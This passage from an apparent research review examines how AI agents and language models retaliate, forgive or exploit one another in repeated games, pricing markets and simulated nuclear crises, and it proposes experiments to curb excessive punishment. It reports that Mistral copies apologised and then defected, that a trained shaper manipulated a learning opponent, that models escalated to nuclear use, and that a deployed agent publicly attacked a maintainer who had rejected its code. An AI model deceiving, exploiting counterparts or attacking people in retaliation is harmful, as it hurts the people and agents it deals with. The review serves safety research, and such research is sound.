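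Another version of the paper shows a Split No-Comm game in which Bob defects once and Alice then defects in every later round, although Bob tries to cooperate again. Piche and colleagues call this grim trigger. If Bob kept cooperating for the eight rounds left in a ten-round game, he would lose eight times as much as he had taken from her. The two example games show that Advantage Alignment can produce both a forgiving agent and an unforgiving one, but they can't show how common either response is.

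It is also unclear why Alice keeps defecting, because retaliation raises her own score in these games. If she defects in the prisoner's dilemma after Bob has returned to cooperation, she earns 5 instead of 3. She may be retaliating too much, or she may be exploiting him. A game in which retaliation lowered her score, as in the experiments where people paid to punish, would distinguish these explanations.

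### Shaping for exploitation or cooperation

Garcia Segura and colleagues used opponent shaping for a different purpose. Their method, ShapeLLM, trained a small Gemma model as a "shaper" against an ordinary learner using the same kind of model. The two played sets of five 20-round games. The learner updated its behavior after every game and the shaper only after all five, so the shaper's reward included whatever it gained by changing how the learner played. The shaper could see the last moves and a running count of earlier outcomes, but not the learner's parameters or learning rule.

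| Game | Two plain learners | Shaper and plain learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 and 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each, on average | 2.98 and 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 each |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper when both cooperate | 1.00 each | 5.88 and 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper started out cooperative, then cut its cooperation sharply, held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it little by little. By the end, the shaper nearly always defected, while the learner cooperated in nearly every round and earned a tenth of what two defectors earn. In Chicken, the shaper went straight until the learner settled on giving way.

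The learner lost heavily, but this was exploitation rather than retaliation, since it had done nothing to provoke the shaper. The shaper's behavior depended on its rewards. With a bonus for mutual cooperation, the same method produced a shaper that taught the learner to cooperate. In Stag Hunt, where both players do best by cooperating, the shaper did this without a bonus. Plain learners settled on the worse outcome in 90% of runs, and the shaper consistently led them to the better one.

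A shaper gains its advantage by changing what its opponent learns. The tests of Advantage Alignment did not cover this kind of manipulation, because the agents had stopped learning when the researchers tested them against exploiters. An agent that continues to learn from its dealings with customers and suppliers could be vulnerable to it, even if the agent retaliates reliably at first.

### Retaliation of a fixed length

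Designers can set the length of retaliation themselves rather than rely on training to produce the right amount. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) built an agent that learns two policies and switches between them. The agent estimates its own future reward, and estimates the other player's by applying its own values to the other's position. The cooperative policy maximizes a weighted sum of the two estimates. The punishing policy subtracts the other player's estimate, so the agent treats the other player's loss as a gain, which resembles vengefulness but lasts only while it is punishing.

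The agent keeps a running total of how much less it gets from the other player's moves than it would expect from a cooperator. When the total exceeds a threshold, the agent punishes for a fixed number of steps, resets the total to zero and cooperates again. Some small offences therefore go unpunished. But because the punishment has a fixed length, an offence that barely pushes the total over the threshold is punished for as long as a much larger one.

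The switching rule worked well in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent with only the cooperative policy earned 0.7 a round against a standard learner, which earned 3.7. With both policies, the agent taught the learner to cooperate, and together they earned 5.99 out of a possible 6. Two standard learners playing each other earned a combined 2. By the end of training, the agent hardly punished the learner.

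Punishment was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, a game in which two players earn points by picking apples. The apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, which earns no points. A player can put the other out of action for five rounds by "zapping" it, so retaliation can be more severe than refusing to help. The table compares the two versions of the agent when each trained with a standard learner.

| | Cooperative policy only | Switching between policies |
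|---|---|---|
| Zaps attempted by the agent | 31,000 | 60,000 |
| Zaps that hit | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Dirt cleaned by the learner | 160 | 189 |
| Combined reward | 18 | 16 |

The switching agent attempted about twice as many zaps, and the learner did more of the unpaid cleaning, but the two earned less together, probably because a player who has just been zapped can't clean. Both pairs earned more than two standard learners, who got 14. However, chance could explain all of these gaps, because each version was run only five times and results varied widely between runs. Morri and colleagues counted the zaps but not the offences that led to them, so their data can't show whether the agent punished too often or too long for the harm it suffered.

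### Pricing algorithms that respond to a price cut

None of these three studies of social dilemmas compares the offender's loss with the harm it did or with the smallest loss that would have deterred it. The ratios above come from the games' payoffs and a few examples. Research on pricing algorithms comes closer to measuring whether retaliation is proportionate, because economists force one algorithm to cut its price for a single period and then record prices and profits. The forced cut works like an execution error, since both algorithms then resume their usual behavior.

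In these experiments, two sellers cooperate by keeping prices high and defect by undercutting each other. Customers pay more when the sellers cooperate and benefit from any retaliation, so forgiveness between sellers is not desirable here. But the measurements still show how training leads sellers to respond when they are undercut.

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues published the best-known result. Their algorithms learned by trial and error to charge high prices, without being instructed to collude. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) quotes them attributing the high prices to strategies that punish for a limited time and then gradually return to cooperation.

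*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of algorithms. Each algorithm chose among 15 prices and remembered only each seller's last price. In this market, competing sellers would charge 1.47, and a monopolist would charge 1.93. The trained pairs charged about 1.78 on average. After one algorithm was forced to cut its price, the other lowered its own by an average of 0.30, to the competitive level. In 98% of pairs, prices returned to their earlier pattern, after an average of 4.7 periods.

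The seller that cut its price gained 0.035 in profit during that period and lost 0.208 afterwards. By the model's profit formula, the rival lost roughly 0.1 from being undercut. The response therefore cost the seller about twice what the rival had lost and about six times what deterrence required, which looks excessive by either measure.

The rival's price cut may not be retaliation, however much it costs the offender, because the rival also cuts its price after a favor. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also forced sellers to raise their price for one period, which brings the rival more customers, and the rival still lowered its price, to about 1.51. In nine out of ten pairs, prices would eventually return to the same pattern from any starting point. The researchers conclude that the fall in prices is just part of the path back to that pattern, whatever caused the disturbance.

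The response also did not deter every kind of undercutting. The researchers calculated the best plan for exploiting each algorithm, given how it would react, and found that it would have raised a seller's profits by 17.5% on average. The algorithms had never tried such plans in training, so they kept prices high without needing to deter them. The same response was six times too large for one simple offence but too weak, or too predictable, to stop a better-planned one. Measuring the penalty for a single type of offence can therefore be a misleading test of how well an agent protects itself.

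Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote a rule by hand, in the same format the algorithms use, that punished an undercutter for exactly as long as it kept undercutting. Training could have found such a rule but did not, so the algorithms' simplicity was not the cause of the disproportionate retaliation. The learned behavior also depended heavily on the partner an algorithm had trained with. When the researchers paired algorithms from different training runs, with learning switched off, prices fell most of the way to the competitive level.

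The length and pattern of the response to a price cut vary with the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), demand changes from period to period and the algorithms can observe it. After a price cut, both sellers charge low prices for several periods regardless of demand, then quickly return to high prices. The low prices stay somewhat above the competitive level.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested more advanced algorithms, which use neural networks and can set any price within a range. After 50,000 periods of training, a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests. In those cases, the rival typically punished the cut for one period, and prices then rose gradually to their earlier level. Of the cuts that were unprofitable for one period, 83% were still unprofitable when the seller repeated them for five.

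This description covers only the tests in which retaliation was strong enough to deter undercutting. In the other 64%, Frick's algorithms retaliated too little to deter it, and undercutting was profitable, though usually by no more than a few hundredths of a percent. About a fifth of these simulations showed some punishment, but it was too weak, and further training did not strengthen it.

The learning method also made a large difference. When Frick tried another common method in the same market, the sellers earned more than 80% of the extra profit available from colluding. They did this without punishing each other, by charging high prices whatever the rival did. Either seller would have profited by undercutting the other, but neither learned to.

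Frick also mapped one representative run in detail and found that the response depended on the size of the price change. After a small cut, prices returned to their high level. After a larger one, they settled near the competitive level and stayed there, so a single large cut led to permanent losses. Each seller tended to charge low prices when the other did and high prices when the other did. Once both prices had fallen far enough, this tendency alone kept them low.

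## Tests of language models and incidents in use

Developers did not train the language models in this section specifically to resist exploitation, so their behavior gives a baseline for judging models trained that way. *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (Akata et al., 2025) found that GPT-4, a model from 2023, kept defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma after its partner had defected once, much like a grim trigger player. Later tests have found some models that retaliate almost every time and others that retaliate too rarely to deter anyone.

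### How often models forgive a defection

For *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments with small models from OpenAI and Google. In most of the tournaments, the models also faced ten fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. A Claude model joined the last tournament. The prompts included the payoffs, the earlier moves, the chance that the match would end after each round, and an instruction to maximize total score. The models made almost 32,000 decisions in total.

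In these matches, a player gained 2 points by defecting against a cooperator, and lost 3 if it then went back to cooperating and the other player retaliated. A victim therefore had to retaliate against at least two-thirds of defections to deter them, and more if the match might end before it could retaliate. The minimum is 74% when each round has a 10% chance of being the last, and 89% when the chance is 25%. The table compares these minimums with how often each model defected after it had cooperated and the other player had defected.

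| Tournament | Needed to deter | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of ending | 74% | 85% | 97% | did not play |
| The same, with a random player added in every phase | 74% | 77% | 89% | did not play |
| 25% chance of ending | 89% | 82% | 98% | did not play |
| 10% chance of ending, mostly language models | 74% | 53% | 91% | 37% |

Gemini retaliated more often than deterrence required in all four tournaments, while Claude retaliated only half as often as deterrence required. But many of the defections came from players that defected repeatedly or at random. Cooperating with such players only loses points, so some of Gemini's harshness was sensible. The payoffs also limited how severe any single retaliation could be. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once.

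A model's retaliation rate depended about as much on its opponents as on which company developed it. GPT-4o-mini retaliated against 85% of defections when most of its opponents were fixed strategies and 53% when most were language models. Both models also forgave more when the tournament kept adding a random player. If that difference is more than chance, it is strange, because a random player ignores what others do and forgiving it gains nothing. It would make sense only if the models treated random defections as mistakes by a cooperator.

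In one tournament, each round had a 75% chance of being the last, so no amount of retaliation within the game could deter defection. GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 96% of its moves and died out. Gemini cooperated in 2% and grew from two players to 16 of the 24. Selecting agents by score therefore favored the harsher model here, but it favored plain defection rather than revenge, as in the evolutionary simulations of rivalry.

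All of these models are now old. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested four much newer ones between August and October 2026. Each scenario covered a single round rather than a whole game. The researchers told two copies of a model how the last round had supposedly gone, let each decide whether to apologize, showed each the other's decision, and then asked both for their next move. Each model went through 510 scenarios in which one copy had defected on the other. The table shows how often the victim cooperated in the next round when the offender had apologized.

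| Model | Victim cooperated after an apology |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 21% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini offenders nearly always apologized and then nearly always cooperated. A victim that defected was therefore usually defecting against an offender that had already returned to cooperating, and taking exactly as much from it as the offence had taken from the victim.

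Whether this much retaliation exceeds what deterrence requires depends on the payoffs, which differed across the three versions of the game the researchers used. If the game went on indefinitely, a victim would have to retaliate against a quarter of defections in two of the versions to make a single defection unprofitable. In the third, where cooperating yields so little that defecting is very tempting, it would have to retaliate against every one. The rates in the table combine all three versions. GPT-5.5's victims retaliated against about a third of defections, which would be enough in two of the versions and far too little in the third.

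### Apologies and payments

Claude was the only model whose offenders often failed to apologize, so its victims' responses with and without an apology can be compared. They cooperated 76% of the time after an apology and 46% without one. This doesn't establish that apologies increase cooperation, because the model chose when to apologize. Claude apologized more often when the scenario mentioned that both sides had apologized before, and that history may also have made the victim more likely to cooperate.

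In a second experiment with 480 scenarios, an offender that apologized could also take over part of the victim's penalty. After a one-sided defection, the offender had a penalty of 0 and the victim 10, so a transfer of 5 would make their penalties equal.

| Model | Offenders that paid | Average payment | Victims that then cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 |
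| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 6 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 |

For GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the offender lost something by paying and the conflict ended, as happens in feuding societies that accept payment. Gemini's victims often defected when the offender apologized without paying, so payment may have made a difference for Gemini. Among Claude's pairs, both sides cooperated in 9 of the 16 cases without payment but in only 3 of the 14 with it. Mistral's victims took the money and defected. Because the offenders chose whether to pay, these differences don't isolate the effect of payment. They are also rough, since there were at most 30 cases per model.

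Mistral's results also show why a test has to measure moves and not messages. In the first experiment, exploited copies of Mistral apologized to the copy that had just exploited them. In all 30 scenarios with no earlier history, both copies apologized and then defected. A developer who read only the messages would have thought Mistral was the most forgiving of the four models.

### How large the response is

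The prisoner's dilemma allows only two moves, but firms in a market can choose among many levels of output, so a researcher can measure the size of a response. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, put two Gemini Pro agents in such a market. Each firm's profit was its own output multiplied by the difference between 15 and the total output. The agents learned to limit their output to 3.75 each, which earned each of them 28.1.

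In round six, the researchers forced one firm to raise its output to 5.625. Its profit rose by 3.5 to 31.6, and the other agent's profit fell by 7.0. That agent then raised its own output to 5.0, which would cut the first firm's profit by 7.0 if that firm kept producing 5.625. The retaliation therefore equalled the harm done, but it was twice the 3.5 that deterrence required.

Yao and colleagues call this tit-for-tat retaliation, but much of it may be ordinary profit-seeking. Once the opponent was producing 5.625, the agent earned more by producing 5.0 than by staying at 3.75. An agent interested only in profit would have produced about 4.7, so only the last 0.3 looks like punishment, and it lowered the agent's profit by just 0.1.

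The test of forgiveness is weak for a different reason. After the betrayal, the researchers cut the opponent's output to 2.5, well below the cooperative level, and the agent immediately returned to 3.75. This shows that the agent accepted a generous concession, but not how it would have responded if the opponent had simply resumed cooperating, as usually happens after an execution error. The published result is also a single illustrated run.

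The same study includes a small test of vengefulness. In a single run, one agent overproduced slightly in round nine, and another replied in the final round by producing 5.25, the most profitable response. A vengeful agent would have produced more to punish the first.

Models behaved far more harshly when the setting was a war. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

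| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use or worse | Games with a strategic nuclear threat or worse | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, though the model's own choices were already extensive nuclear use in one case and a final nuclear warning in the other. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some kind of concession. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. Payne also describes a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

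GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. Without a deadline, it was so restrained that its opponents learned they could escalate safely, and it lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and its typical peak escalation rose from nuclear posturing to beyond the threat of a strategic strike. Depending on the scenario, the model was either easy to exploit or ready to use nuclear weapons, so testers who used only one kind of scenario would have found only one of these problems.

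It's hard to say how much of this was retaliation. The players moved simultaneously and wanted territory, so many escalations were attacks to gain it or attempts to strike first. Every game also ended with a winner and a loser, and in the theory of repeated games such contests favor rivals over partners. The prompts also gave the leaders personalities and described one as risk-tolerant. The options are ranked by how extreme they are, with no common measure of what each side lost, so nobody can compare the harm done by a reply with the harm that provoked it.

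Some of the reasoning the models wrote resembles a culture of honor. In one game, Claude wrote that further escalation could be catastrophic but escalated anyway, on the grounds that otherwise "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". After one accidental escalation, Gemini planned to use the resulting impression of recklessness to hold on to territory rather than put the accident right. A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its move, but in these cases the moves were consistent with the reasoning.

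### Punishment without retaliation

By contrast, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found that how much punishment an agent received in one round of a public goods game hardly predicted how much it dealt out in the next. The correlation was between −0.13 and 0.12 for all six model sizes tested, where 0 means no relationship. Agents played in groups of four for ten rounds, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target. All the agents ran on Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

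The agents had little chance to take revenge, so its apparent complete absence in Teo's result may reflect missing information more than a forgiving disposition. The prompt for the punishment decision listed what each member had contributed in the current round. It didn't mention any punishment the agent had received, and it stated that targets would not learn who had punished them. People who retaliated in the laboratory usually knew whom to blame.

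At three of the six model sizes, the agents also gave more punishment to members who contributed more. At two of those sizes, they did so from the first round, when there was no earlier round to retaliate for. Only the largest model clearly directed its punishment at low contributors. The option to punish lowered final contributions by up to 2.3 tokens out of 20, whereas in comparable experiments with people it raised them by about 12. A small model that has not understood the game would produce the same outcome, so the outcome alone does not show that the agents were spiteful.

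### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers tell the models to do. In a companion game to their market, Yao and colleagues instructed agents to match a low bid and, if the opponent exploited them, to punish it with a high bid in the next round, so an agent that retaliates in this game is following instructions. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) uses a gentler prompt, which still names tit-for-tat as a possible strategy and asks the model to consider reciprocity. Not every change of wording matters, however. Teo tried four names for the same punishment, including "fee" and "deduction", and found no consistent effect.

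Scoring can also create differences. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) counts an answer as a defection if the program can't read it after one retry. A model that often gets the format wrong would seem more hostile than it is, and an unreadable answer just after an opponent's defection would count as retaliation.

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models through the Lens of Game Theory* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) defines forgivingness as the share of an opponent's defections that a player answers with cooperation, and retaliation as defecting right after the opponent does. By this definition, a player that always defects gets the highest possible score for retaliation, although it isn't responding to anything. A test therefore also has to record how often the player defects after its opponent cooperates. The models in the tournaments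 by Payne and Alloui-Cros pass this check, except in the tournament with very short matches, because they almost never broke off mutual cooperation.

Singh and colleagues played language models against 240 classical strategies and describe the models as nice, easily provoked and generous. But they don't name the models, and their table of scores lists classical strategies, so it gives no forgivingness score for any particular model. Both measures also capture only how often a player retaliates, whereas GPT-4's fault in the early experiment was that it never stopped retaliating.

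Model size can also reverse a result. Teo's smaller models contributed more when the prompt described the game as a competition than when it described a team effort, and the larger ones contributed less. Models of all sizes failed to reliably reduce their contributions in a round that the prompt announced as the last. But Teo also describes a 2026 benchmark by Affonso, covering 25 models and 38 games, in which models collapsed into defection in the last round. Cooperation rates in that benchmark differed by a factor of 48, so claims that language models are forgiving or vengeful apply only to the models tested.

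The prisoner's dilemma and its well-known strategies appear in many textbooks, so a model that plays tit-for-tat may be repeating what it has read without having any general tendency to reciprocate. Payne and Alloui-Cros varied how long matches were likely to last, partly to make memorized answers less useful. They found that the models' explanations often discussed the opponent's likely strategy, and that Gemini adjusted its play sharply to the length of the match. This is evidence of more than recall, but a model can reason about a game and still recognize it from textbooks, so its play may not predict how it would treat a supplier who delivers late.

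### Measuring capabilities and propensities instead

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that more prisoner's dilemma experiments are unlikely to help. Results from simple games don't generalize to complex settings, and in complex settings it's hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Models react strongly to framing unrelated to the game's structure, and they have probably seen the classic games in training. A model that pursues goals poorly may cooperate out of incompetence, which would be falsely reassuring. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and they could easily recognize one if the scenario is unlike anything they meet in use.

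The point about incompetence fits Teo's small models well but applies less to the strongest ones. The models in Payne's crises planned around reputations and bluffed, even if their play was flawed in other ways. Models' ability to recognize tests is likely to become a bigger problem as they improve. Running a nuclear power in a crisis is also different from the work a shopping agent is asked to do.

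Tilli proposes to break cooperation down into separate properties and study each with many different tasks. Some are capabilities, meaning what an agent is able to do, and others are propensities, meaning what it tends to do. Researchers would measure how far an agent has a property, and separately find out how that property affects what happens when agents interact. Several of the properties on the foundation's list bear on retaliation:

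- how easily others can exploit the agent, and whether it protects itself or imposes costs on exploiters
- whether it dislikes others' gains, out of spite or a wish to come out ahead
- how well it judges whom to trust
- whether it punishes others to uphold a norm

This would separate causes of excessive retaliation that a single defection rate lumps together. An agent may retaliate too much because it wrongly thinks someone cheated it, because it can't work out how much retaliation would be enough to deter, or because it values the other side's loss. Each cause needs a different remedy. The list covers whether an agent penalizes exploiters but not how large the penalties are compared with the offence, so a test of proportion would have to add that.

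Tilli concedes that the approach may fail if researchers define the properties badly or overlook an important one. She still thinks simulated scenarios could help check whether the properties predict how agents behave together. She also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on any baseline. Developers have shaped current models' propensities mostly by training them to be helpful and harmless, so those propensities probably reveal little about agents trained for other purposes. She writes that it will be important to watch how such properties develop as agents become harder to exploit. None of the game tests above does this, because none compares a model before and after training to resist exploitation.

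### When an agent in use strikes back

Outside experiments, agents can do things that the games don't allow. According to a report from February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. A public attack can damage a person's reputation and is far more severe than withholding cooperation.

Whether "retaliation" is the right word depends on why the agent attacked. The order of events suggests it was responding to the rejection, but its instructions matter just as much. If its operator had told it to defend its work in public, or to write about whatever happened to it, the attack would be partly the operator's doing, like the punishments that Yao and colleagues wrote into a prompt. Calling the agent "vengeful" would assume still more about its motives, because a model that has learned from many angry posts by people can write one without wanting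 to hurt anyone.

The case also does not involve resisting exploitation, because a maintainer who turns down a contribution takes nothing from the contributor. A personal attack is plainly out of proportion to the harm of having code rejected. It makes little sense to ask whether the attack was proportionate as a deterrent, because there was no offence to deter. If such attacks made maintainers afraid to reject code, they would work as intimidation, as they did for the simulated bullies who gained a fearsome reputation by beating people who had cooperated.

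One case like this shows that an agent in use can respond to a setback by attacking a person, but not how often that happens. People write about the agent that attacks someone and not about the many whose code is rejected without incident, so even a long list of attacks would be little help in estimating the rate without a count of rejections. One case also can't separate the influence of the model from that of its instructions. Someone with the agent's logs could test this by restarting it many times from the moment of the rejection, with its original instructions and with neutral ones, and counting how often it attacks under each.

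AI agents don't always retaliate when they are exploited. When people stole from its fridge, Anthropic's shopkeeping agent did not try to harm them.

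## Training agents that are hard to exploit but not punitive

Developers who want agents to protect themselves without punishing excessively need to know how training could lead an agent to value punishment for its own sake. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes four ways this could happen. It defines spite as wanting to frustrate others' desires for its own sake, at least in some circumstances. This includes vengefulness and ill will towards everybody or a particular group. An agent that punishes only to prevent further offences isn't spiteful by this definition, however harshly it punishes.

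### Four routes to spite

Training may reward spite because it can work as a commitment, as it did for the owners whom thieves left alone because they knew them to be vengeful. This pressure depends on whether others can see the spite. Macé and colleagues expect it in games like Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The more likely one driver is to go straight, the less the other gains by doing the same. Macé and colleagues suggest leaving games with this structure out of training, but many real negotiations share it, and an agent that never practised them might handle them badly.

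Training can also reward spite. If a developer keeps only the agent that does best in its group, an agent can improve its chances by hurting the others. An agent that can either earn 1 more or make its closest rival lose 2 gains more in the ranking by hurting the rival. Macé and colleagues suggest judging agents by their absolute scores, rewarding them partly for benefiting others, and replacing contests with tasks that teach the same skills, except where safety methods need contests, such as debates between two models. Absolute scores don't remove every pressure towards harshness, though. Wolfe and Plotkin's simulated learners maximized only their own payoffs and still went through a long unforgiving phase.

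Models that learn from human demonstrations may learn spite, because people often retaliate even when they gain nothing by it. A model trained to copy this behavior may also acquire the motive. Negotiators also tend to overestimate how far the other side's gain is their own loss, and a model could learn that mistake too. The remedy is to filter the demonstrations and to tell the people who write them how to behave in a dispute. A company can do this for the examples it commissions, but it would be much harder to do for the ordinary text that models learn from first, which is enormous and full of quarrels.

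The last route is faulty generalization, in which an agent learns to punish where punishing is useful and then also does it where it isn't. Macé and colleagues think this may have happened to people, who plausibly evolved a desire for revenge because it deterred attacks but also take revenge on strangers they will never meet again. A general preference for punishing may be easier for a network to learn than how to calculate the punishment needed to deter in each case. Threats that an agent never carries out in training are especially dangerous, because training never corrects them. The remedy is to search for situations that provoke the model into conflict and penalize any spite it shows.

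But Macé and colleagues want agents to punish sometimes, so a developer has to tell spite apart from sensible punishment before penalizing spite. They call for better tests, including ways to examine the reasoning behind a punishment, and for evidence that the remedies don't make agents less competitive.

Macé and colleagues focus on an agent's motives because they expect these to last even if the rest of its training goes wrong. It is uncertain whether developers can shape motives reliably. If habits from early training become lasting goals, developers have to predict both the habits and the resulting goals. If early habits have no lasting effect, the agent's goals depend on the training objective and the kinds of goal that networks learn most easily, and the best option may be to use fewer contests that reward harming others. Macé and colleagues say they are not confident that either approach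 would work on an AI whose goals had already gone wrong.

### Worse deals for agents without spite

Removing spite could also make an agent easier to exploit. Suppose two agents have to divide 10 units, and each gets only 2 if they fail to agree. A selfish agent accepts any offer above 2. A spiteful agent that counts half of the other's share as its own loss rejects anything below 4. At 4, the other agent gets 6, so the deal is worth 4 − 3 = 1 to the spiteful agent, the same as failing to agree (2 − 1 = 1).

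If the other side knows this, it offers 4, so spite nearly doubles the agent's share. If it doesn't know and offers 3, the talks fail. Compared with a deal at 3, the spiteful agent loses 1 and the other side loses 5.

Macé and colleagues raise this worry but expect the effect to be small. Other agents may not know what determines an agent's preferences, or may have committed to a way of bargaining before any developer made that agent less spiteful. In either case, they would hardly react to the change. Macé and colleagues also think that reducing spite matters most if alignment has failed, in which case the agent that gets the worse deal is misaligned. On balance, they consider efforts to reduce spite moderately more likely to do good than harm.

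For the first route, their argument about hidden preferences implies that spite can't work as a commitment or earn an agent better deals if others can't tell how spiteful it is. Training therefore wouldn't select for spite on that ground. The argument is weaker for commercial agents, because anyone who negotiates with thousands of copies of the same model will soon find out how low an offer it accepts.

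A developer can get the same protection without spite by setting the lowest offer the agent will accept. Once the other side knows the rule, an agent that refuses every offer below 4 gets the same deals as the spiteful agent, but it gains nothing from hurting anyone after the talks fail. The rule still causes breakdowns when the other side doesn't know about it, so it works best if the developer announces it, as Murase and Baek recommend for CAPRI.

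### Six predictions

Evidence from theory, simulations and history suggests six predictions about when trained agents will retaliate excessively. None has been tested in language models trained to resist exploitation, and any of them could be false.

1. Retaliation becomes more excessive when developers rank agents against each other. In simulations of small populations, competition on relative score favored more retaliation than deterrence needs, though much of what spread was plain defection.
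2. Retaliation grows relative to the harm when offences are hard to trace. So far only the arithmetic of deterrence supports this.
3. Retaliation grows when onlookers reward toughness. Simulated agents who always fought back did well only if others heard about it, but insulted Southern students reacted no more strongly in front of witnesses.
4. Retaliation grows when no third party enforces agreements. In simulations, effective police left few agents who always fought back, and the American county data point the same way less securely.
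5. Retaliation becomes less excessive when accidental defections in training force agents to carry out their threats. Calculations show that unforgiving players then lose much of their score, but nobody has shown that this changes what a language model learns.
6. Retaliation becomes less excessive when agents train with varied partners. This has the thinnest support. Wolfe and Plotkin's learners regained their forgiveness when their learning rates varied, and earlier versions of an agent helped Advantage Alignment avoid greed in one game, but neither study tested how a network's retaliation changes with its partners.

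With tracing and enforcement, whether retaliation is disproportionate depends on whether it is compared with the harm done or with the least retaliation that would deter exploitation. When exploiters are hard to trace, deterrence takes more retaliation, so an agent can respond well beyond the harm and still do no more than deterrence requires. A reliable enforcer may make an agent's own retaliation unnecessary for deterrence, so agents that train with one might retaliate less and still exceed what deterrence requires.

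### An experiment with fines

Researchers could test the predictions about errors, tracing and enforcement together by training agents in a simulated market. Ten agents trade for 50 rounds. In each round, every agent places one order and receives one to fill. Filling an order takes 1 point from the supplier and gives the buyer 3, so a supplier that doesn't deliver saves 1 point and deprives the buyer of 3. A buyer that receives nothing gets the name of a suspect and may fine it up to 15 points, losing a third of that amount itself. Because fining lowers the buyer's own score, researchers couldn't mistake greed for retaliation, as they could in the games Piche and colleagues used.

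Eight of the ten agents are copies of the model in training. The other two are exploiters, which put pressure on the model to resist exploitation. They follow a fixed rule of cheating each buyer for as long as cheating that buyer has been profitable. Only the exploiters can see whose order they are filling, so the trained agents can't retaliate by withholding goods from a particular offender and have to use fines.

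Three features of the market vary:

- In half of the training runs, one order in twenty fails by accident, and sometimes the same supplier fails several times in a row. In the other half, there are no accidents.
- The suspect's name is either always right or right only one time in four. When it is wrong, it belongs to a randomly chosen bystander.
- Buyers either have nobody to turn to, or can pay 0.2 to complain to an enforcer. The enforcer finds the real supplier nine times in ten and makes it pay the buyer 3.

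Together these make eight kinds of training. Researchers should run each at least 20 times, because results can vary a lot between runs. For example, two of the eight runs with Advantage Alignment produced greedy agents. The table shows the fine at which cheating stops being profitable if buyers fine or complain whenever they can.

| | Smallest fine that deters | Average loss to bystanders per offence |
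|---|---|---|
| Names always right, no enforcer | 1 | 0 |
| Names right one time in four, no enforcer | 4 | 3 |
| Enforcer available | 0 | 0 |

With poor tracing, even the smallest fine that deters takes three times as much from bystanders as from offenders on average.

Accidents give agents a reason to moderate their fines. An agent that always fines 15 when 1 would be enough spends 5 each time instead of a third of a unit. Without accidents, it spends this only until exploiters learn to leave it alone. With accidents, it also issues fines after two or three failed orders in every game, which lowers its score by about an eighth, not counting the fines it receives from equally harsh copies of itself.

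After training, the researchers switch off learning and place each agent among nine scripted traders. All nine deliver every order, except that one of them fails once. The researchers then play the same game without the failure, which shows what the agent does when nobody has provoked it. The difference between the two games provides three measurements:

- the total loss the agent imposes on the offender
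- the number of rounds before the agent behaves as it did in the game without a failure
- the loss it imposes on everyone else.

Suppose an agent fines a correctly identified offender 6, twice the harm done, and then stops. If identifications are always correct, deterrence requires a fine of only 1, so the agent's fine is six times what is needed. If they are correct one time in four, deterrence requires 4, and the same fine is one and a half times what is needed. With an enforcer, deterrence requires no fine from the agent, so the whole 6 is excess. Researchers should report differences as well as ratios, because the ratio is undefined when the required fine is zero.

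Testing the predictions about ranking, onlookers and partners would take one more version of the training for each. The ranking version would reward agents for beating the group's average. The onlooker version would show the exploiters every fine an agent has imposed on anyone. The partner version would replace some of the copies with other models and add exploiters that follow different rules.

| Prediction | Result that would refute it |
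|---|---|
| Accidents make retaliation less excessive | Agents trained with accidents fine a single failure as heavily, and recover as slowly, as agents trained without them |
| Poor tracing increases retaliation | Fines are no higher when names are usually wrong |
| The lack of an enforcer increases retaliation | Agents trained with an enforcer impose equally large fines |
| Ranking makes retaliation more excessive | Agents rewarded for beating the average impose no larger fines than agents rewarded for their own score |
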